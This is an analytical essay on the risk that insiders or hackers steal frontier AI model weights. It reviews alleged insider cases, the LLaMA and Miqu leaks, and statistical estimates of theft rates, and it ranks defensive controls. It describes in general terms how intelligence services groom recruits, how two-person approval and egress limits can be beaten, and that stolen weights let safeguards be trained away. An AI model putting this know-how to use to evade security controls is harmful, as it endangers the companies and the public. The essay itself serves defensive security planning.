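Employers can reply that they need many of these logs anyway to fix faults, and that staff have little claim to privacy on a machine that holds model weights. Records can also clear innocent people, as ByteDance's login records may have done for the colleague Tian Keyu allegedly blamed. A company that cannot watch its engineers may have to restrict them more, and many engineers would rather have their commands logged than wait for each one to be approved.

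This reply is convincing for monitoring the systems that hold weights, but much less so for reading everyone's email and chat. Facade produced its results at Google from records of who opened what, along with staff members' meetings, code reviews and place in the organisation, without using the text of their messages.

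## How much risk comes from broad engineering access

Monitoring misses many insiders, so a company's risk still depends on how many people can access its model weights and how often one of those people tries to steal the weights. Nobody knows how often that happens, and the known cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they can be used to compare the access people had with the access their jobs required.

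| Person, role and legal status | Access held | Access the job needed | Motive | Time to detection | Control most likely to have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google software engineer; convicted of trade-secret theft, appealing | Documents on AI chips, machines and cluster software | The GPU documents, perhaps not those on TPUs | A job, then his own company, in China | About 19 months | Blocking uploads to personal accounts |
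| Xuechen Li, xAI researcher; accused in a civil suit | Trade secrets about the Grok model | Probably most of the same | A job at a competitor, according to xAI | 17 days | Blocking copies to personal devices |
| Ahmad Abouammo, Twitter media manager; convicted of acting as a foreign agent | A few users' account records | Unclear | Money | Not public | A second person's approval for each lookup |
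| Ali Alzabarah, Twitter reliability engineer; charged, never tried | Users' private data, through a leftover permission | None of it | A secure post for himself, his notes suggest | 195 days | Removing the leftover permission |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI product engineer; charged, not yet tried | Offices and internal documents | Not the executive conference room | Unknown | About two days for the recorder | A locked room and regular checks for devices |
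| Tian Keyu, ByteDance research intern; admits stopping a colleague's programs, disputes the rest | Administrator rights on shared training machines | Control of his own programs | Anger over how colleagues shared computing power | Days to five months, depending on the account | Removing rights over other people's programs and machines |
| Edward Snowden, NSA systems administrator; acknowledges the leak, charged, never tried | Files across the systems he maintained | Much of it, but not his old desk after he changed jobs | To expose surveillance, by his own account | About 11 months | A second person for every transfer to removable media |

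Four of the seven insiders (Ding, Alzabarah, Alfozan and Snowden) were non-research engineering staff, although Snowden had become an analyst by the end. Li and Tian did research, and Abouammo was not an engineer. This split is not evidence that engineers are more dangerous than researchers, because companies may employ more engineers, and these cases are known only because somebody noticed them.

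Removing unneeded access would have helped against Alzabarah and Tian, but much less against Ding and Li, whose jobs required access to much of what they copied or allegedly copied.

None of the seven is known to have taken the weights of a leading model. OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). It said this within days of his arrest, while the investigation was still under way.

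The two days in the table cover only the time it took to find the device. The conference room had no camera when someone planted the recorder. OpenAI then added one, and the FBI says it filmed Alfozan checking behind the television the following week. Staff also allegedly found a second recorder in an unattended bag that held his wallet and identification. A more careful spy might have stayed anonymous for longer. Alfozan's lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case, according to *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026).

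### Llama and Miqu

Two well-known sets of model weights leaked after their developers had shared them outside the company. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers, approving them case by case. The following month someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks, CyberScoop reported. The Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) later asked Meta how it had assessed the risk of releasing the model and what it had done to prevent abuse.

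An approved researcher is the most likely source of the LLaMA leak, but the public record does not identify the uploader, who could have been a Meta employee.

The origin of the second leak is clearer. In January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared online. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The leaked copy was a compressed version of an older model and carried a watermark.

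Neither company had guarded these weights closely. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study, discussed both leaks in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said Meta had given LLaMA to almost anyone who asked and planned to release it openly anyway. After the Miqu leak, Mensch jokingly suggested that the uploader credit Mistral. The two cases are therefore weak evidence about theft from a company that is trying to stop it. They do show that a developer that sends out complete copies has to trust every recipient's staff as well as its own.

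Some reported leaks involve access to a model rather than theft of its weights. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who reportedly found the restricted model by guessing its location. This is probably the April incident involving Anthropic's contractors, who could use the model but took no weights.

A more direct claim is unconfirmed. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user burner22 claims in *numbat* to be publishing a checkpoint of an unreleased Anthropic model, 7.7 terabytes in 772 parts. The page lists only the first part, and burner22 will not say how they got the checkpoint. As proof, they offer a codename that had supposedly already appeared in leaked code, and files that are consistent with one another. A forger could produce both, so this should not count as a leak without better evidence.

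### What a record of no thefts can prove

As of December 2026, there is no confirmed public case of an engineer stealing the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, gives the highest theft rate reasonably compatible with that record.

Suppose each person with access has the same chance p of stealing the weights in a year. The chance of seeing no thefts in n person-years (one person with access for one year is one person-year) is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so high that this chance is only 5%, then

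p ≈ 3 / n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Any higher rate would probably have produced at least one theft.

Companies do not publish how many people have access, so n is unknown. For illustration, suppose five companies each had 500 people with access for two years, which makes 5,000 person-years. The upper bound is then 3 / 5,000, or 600 thefts per million person-years. At that rate, a company with 2,000 people who could take its weights would average 1.2 thefts a year, with about a 70% chance of at least one in any given year.

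The true rate could be far lower, since 3/n is only a ceiling. But the example shows that a clean record is weak evidence of low risk. The industry would need 300,000 person-years without a theft to bring the ceiling on that company's yearly risk down to 2%. Five companies with 2,000 such people each would take 30 years to reach that total.

Secrecy weakens the evidence further. If only a fraction d of thefts becomes public, the bound rises to 3/(nd). With d at one in ten, the bound rises from 600 per million to 6,000. d is probably low for theft by governments. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also notes that most long-running intrusions last for years before discovery, so the lack of known thefts in the most recent person-years is weak evidence that none occurred.

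An engineer who sells weights to a government sells a copy, so nothing goes missing, and neither side has a reason to disclose the sale. The company may not disclose it either, because California requires it to report a theft of weights only if someone is hurt. Weights posted online are much easier to notice, so the lack of publicly known thefts is better evidence against public leaks than against espionage.

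The rule also assumes that every person-year carries the same risk. Today's models are worth more to a thief than early ones were, which raises the risk, but companies have since added controls, which lower it. Nobody has measured either effect.

### Volunteers: risk grows with headcount

Volunteers, who act on their own initiative, are the easiest insiders to model. Let N be the number of people with access, a the number of attempts per person-year and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. A company should then expect N × a × s successful thefts a year. If they happen independently, the chance of at least one is

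risk = 1 − exp(−N × a × s),

where exp(−x) is the chance that an event expected x times does not happen at all.

The next table sets s at 1, so that every attempt works. All the inputs are illustrations, not measurements of any company.

| Attempts per person-year | 2,000 people with access | 400 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.2% | 0.04% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 0.4% | 0.05% |
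| 1 in 10,000 | 18% | 4% | 0.5% |

The first row is close to the rate of known espionage among Americans with security clearances, about 0.6 per million a year. The last row is about 170 times higher. AI engineers could plausibly far exceed the known espionage rate, since that rate leaves out undiscovered spies and few engineers go through vetting comparable to a clearance. Weights also cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and employees often move between competitors.

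Cases of suspected spying or theft at AI companies are weak evidence for the last row. One case in two years at a company with 5,000 staff is a rate of one per 10,000 person-years, but choosing a company because it had a case inflates the rate, and taking documents or hiding a recorder is much easier than taking terabytes of weights. The uncertainty about *a* is therefore larger than the effect of cutting access from 2,000 people to 50. That cut still reduces the risk about fortyfold in every row, so a company can justify it without knowing which row applies.

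Risks that look small in one year add up over time. At a rate of one attempt per 10,000 person-years, there would be a 63% chance of at least one theft within five years if 2,000 people had unrestricted access.

The model underestimates the risk at a company that cuts only direct access. Suppose 50 people keep direct access, and the other 1,950 can still reach the weights through code deployments or shared libraries, with a 10% chance of success each time they try. The company then has the equivalent of 50 + 195 = 245 people with full access. At the highest rate of attempts, its yearly risk is 2.4%, nearly five times the risk calculated from the permission list alone, and most of it comes from people not on the list.

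### Recruits: a short list may not help

A foreign intelligence service does not wait for a volunteer. It picks people with useful access and approaches them. If it can approach up to m people and each agrees with probability q, the chance of at least one recruit is

1 − (1 − q)^min(m, N),

where min(m, N) is the smaller of the two numbers, because the service has no use for approaching people without access. Take q = 0.02 and m = 30, again purely as illustrations. The chance is then about 45%, whether 2,000 people have access or 50. It falls only when fewer than 30 people have access, and at ten people it is still 18%.

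Ten may also be too few to run a large service, because several teams may each need enough engineers to take turns on call. Just-in-time access doesn't fully avoid the problem, even if only two engineers hold permission at any moment, because a recruited engineer can wait for their turn.

Giving fewer people access helps if an intelligence service doesn't know who has it. Suppose the service approaches 30 of a company's 5,000 employees at random, and each has a 2% chance of agreeing to help. Its chance of recruiting someone with access is about 21% if 2,000 employees have it, but only 0.6% if 50 do. Real recruiters know more than this example assumes, because job titles, conference talks and professional networking sites reveal who runs which systems. A company can still make the list of people with access harder to compile, for instance by keeping it out of tools that every employee can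 search.

The value of q depends on how recruiters work. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that skilled recruiters build a story around what the person already believes, while employers tend to imagine a stranger offering millions of dollars in a dark alley. Someone who wants AI to be open to everyone may hear from a group that shares this goal, and someone worried about safety may hear from someone posing as a journalist. The recruiter first asks for harmless favours, then for ones that break small rules. By the time the person resists, the recruiter can threaten to expose what they have already done.

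Some people can be recruited without such a story. Ana Montes was a clerk at the US Justice Department who openly criticised American policy in Central America. Cuban intelligence noticed and contacted her, and she passed it secrets from 1985 to 2001.

Reporting by staff may reduce this risk more than a shorter access list does. Suppose the service approaches people one at a time, each person who refuses reports the approach with probability p, and the first report ends the campaign. The chance of a recruit is then

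[q / (q + (1 − q)p)] × [1 − ((1 − q)(1 − p))^m].

With p = 0.2, it drops from 45% to about 9%, even with 2,000 people on the list. The drop would be smaller if the service approached several people at once or if the company failed to act on the report. Nevo thinks there is a lot of evidence that training people to recognise and report approaches works, because someone usually suspects a compromised colleague. The suspicion also has to reach somebody who acts on it; the FBI, for example, failed to follow up a report about Robert Hanssen.

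### An expert's two-thirds chance of a leak

Published estimates of the risk are scarce, and the best known uses similar arithmetic. Nevo doubts that any chief executive has 50 employees they are at least 98% confident would not steal the weights. He points out that even with 50 such people, the chance that at least one leaks the weights is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or almost two-thirds.

Nevo did not attach a time period to this figure, and it cannot be a yearly rate. If 2% of people with access stole the weights each year, 500 of them would produce ten thefts a year, which is hard to reconcile with a record of none, even allowing for secrecy. The figure makes more sense as the chance that at least one of 50 people would give in if somebody put serious pressure on all of them. Nevo himself mentions bribery, extortion and ideology. Read this way, the figure is a good reason not to let anyone copy the weights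 alone, but it doesn't measure how likely anyone is to apply that pressure.

In other published work, RAND asked experts to score how feasible an attack is once someone tries it, not how often anyone tries. Oliver Habryka gave a 6% chance that a cloud company would consider stealing Anthropic's weights worth the risk within a year. Neither figure is an estimate of how likely an engineer is to steal a model next year.

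### Which controls help against whom

The two models allow a rough comparison of controls. The next table starts from 2,000 people with access and applies one change at a time. Without any of the controls, the yearly risk from volunteers is 18%, assuming one attempt per 10,000 person-years. The risk from recruits is 45%, assuming the intelligence service makes one attempt if it recruits anyone.

| Change | Risk from volunteers | Risk from recruits | Effect on saboteurs |
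|---|---|---|---|
| Cut access to 50 people | 0.5% | 45% | Helps only if it removes rights to change systems |
| Require a second person, who passes 20% of bad requests | 4% | 19% | Helps with changes that go through review |
| Require a second person, who passes 79% of bad requests | 15% | 38% | Helps little |
| Egress limit that stretches a copy to nine days, with a 20% daily chance of detection | 3% | 6% | None |
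| Screening that halves the number of willing people | 10% | 26% | Similar, if it also finds people with grievances |
| Monitoring that stops a quarter of attempts in time | 14% | 34% | Useful even when it is late |

The approval figures use the formula from Google's production systems, with both assumed and measured rates at which reviewers miss a problem. The figures for recruits are based on the assumption that a service with two recruits has one approve the other's request. If the service makes 30 approaches, it has about a 12% chance of gaining two or more recruits, so approval cannot reduce the risk from recruits below 12% unless the list is also short. With ten people on the list, the chance falls to 1.6%. Cutting access therefore makes approval much stronger, though by itself it does little against a determined service.

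Egress limits rank best against recruits, but this result is fragile. It assumes that someone is watching the network closely enough to catch one transfer in five each day, and that the thief can't carry a disk out of the building, steal a smaller model or add a destination to a legitimate bulk transfer. The combined effect of several controls may also be smaller than multiplying their success rates suggests. For example, if an engineer lies to get a colleague to approve an export, the same lie also explains the traffic that monitoring would otherwise flag.

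For protecting weights, a reasonable order of priority is as follows:

1. Remove access that nobody needs, including indirect access through deployments and shared code. This is cheap and reduces the risk from volunteers whatever the true rate.
2. Require a second person for anything that could copy the weights or change the rules protecting them, and have software enforce it.
3. Limit outgoing data, and hold unusually large transfers until somebody has checked them.
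4. Monitor the few systems that hold weights, where false alarms are rare enough for analysts to investigate each one.
5. Screen applicants and existing staff.

Screening ranks last because most known American spies already held a clearance when they began spying, and because a private employer can't investigate people the way a government can. It would rank higher at a company that hires many remote workers, where meeting each new engineer in person is a cheap way to catch impostors. Monitoring could also move up if detectors improve, but in the best public test so far, Google's detector missed most of the volunteers.

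The order of controls changes for sabotage. Egress limits no longer apply, and N has to include everyone who can alter training code, data or machines. The most useful control is again a second person's approval, combined with software that checks that the machines are running what the reviewers approved. Backups that no single administrator can delete come next, because they limit the damage from a successful attack.

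Know-how is the hardest to protect with any of these, because an engineer can take it away in memory.

### Hackers, suppliers and imitation

Some security specialists would defend against outside hackers first. Only five of the 38 attack routes to the weights that RAND lists fall under human intelligence, and states invest heavily in the digital ones. RAND cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a remark by the FBI's director implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Hackers can also try again after a failed attempt, while a failed attempt to recruit an engineer may be reported to the FBI.

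AI companies may be unusually easy to hack. In 2024, Nevo called machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure" because companies rush products to market and depend on large amounts of software that few people have checked. Some companies have since spent heavily on security.

Hackers can gain an engineer's access without recruiting an engineer. In an attack that began in 2019, hackers thought to work for Russian intelligence broke into the software company SolarWinds and altered the system that assembled its products. The company's developers saw only their own legitimate code, while about 18,000 organisations installed a version with a hidden way in. The hackers then chose more than 200 of those organisations to exploit, and by one estimate had about 14 months of undetected access.

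*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two attacks on Fireworks, which provides AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers. In the second, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, used the provider to run their own program on those machines, and got datasets and other AI-related data. Fireworks attributed the attack to outsiders, so vetting its own engineers would not have prevented it.

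A competitor may not need the weights. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. This imitates the rival's model without copying it, and requires only a customer account. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 were very uncertain how feasible distillation and other AI-specific attacks were.

A company that wants a cheaper competing product would probably prefer distillation to bribing an engineer. Distillation is less useful to someone who wants an unreleased model, because there is no public service to query. Stolen weights also let the thief remove the model's safeguards through further training.

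How much this should lower the priority of insider controls depends on the size of both risks. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that hackers have a 20% chance of stealing the weights in a given year. If volunteers add a separate 18% risk, the total is about 34%, and cutting access to 50 people lowers it to about 20%. If volunteers add only 2%, the same cut lowers the total from about 22% to about 20%, and the money might be better spent on fixing software.

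In practice, a company rarely faces such a stark choice. Nevo explained that RAND put insiders and criminal hacking groups in the same class partly because the defences against them overlap. A hacker who takes over an engineer's account faces the same approval rule and egress limit as the engineer would. With 2,000 accounts able to reach the weights, the hacker can also try to steal the password or session for any of them.

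Insiders could account for a larger share of the risk as network security improves. If a company isolates its weights from the internet, a foreign intelligence service that used to rely on hacking has more reason to recruit an insider. The engineers who maintain the isolated machines would then be among the most valuable people to recruit, and there might be fewer than 30 of them.
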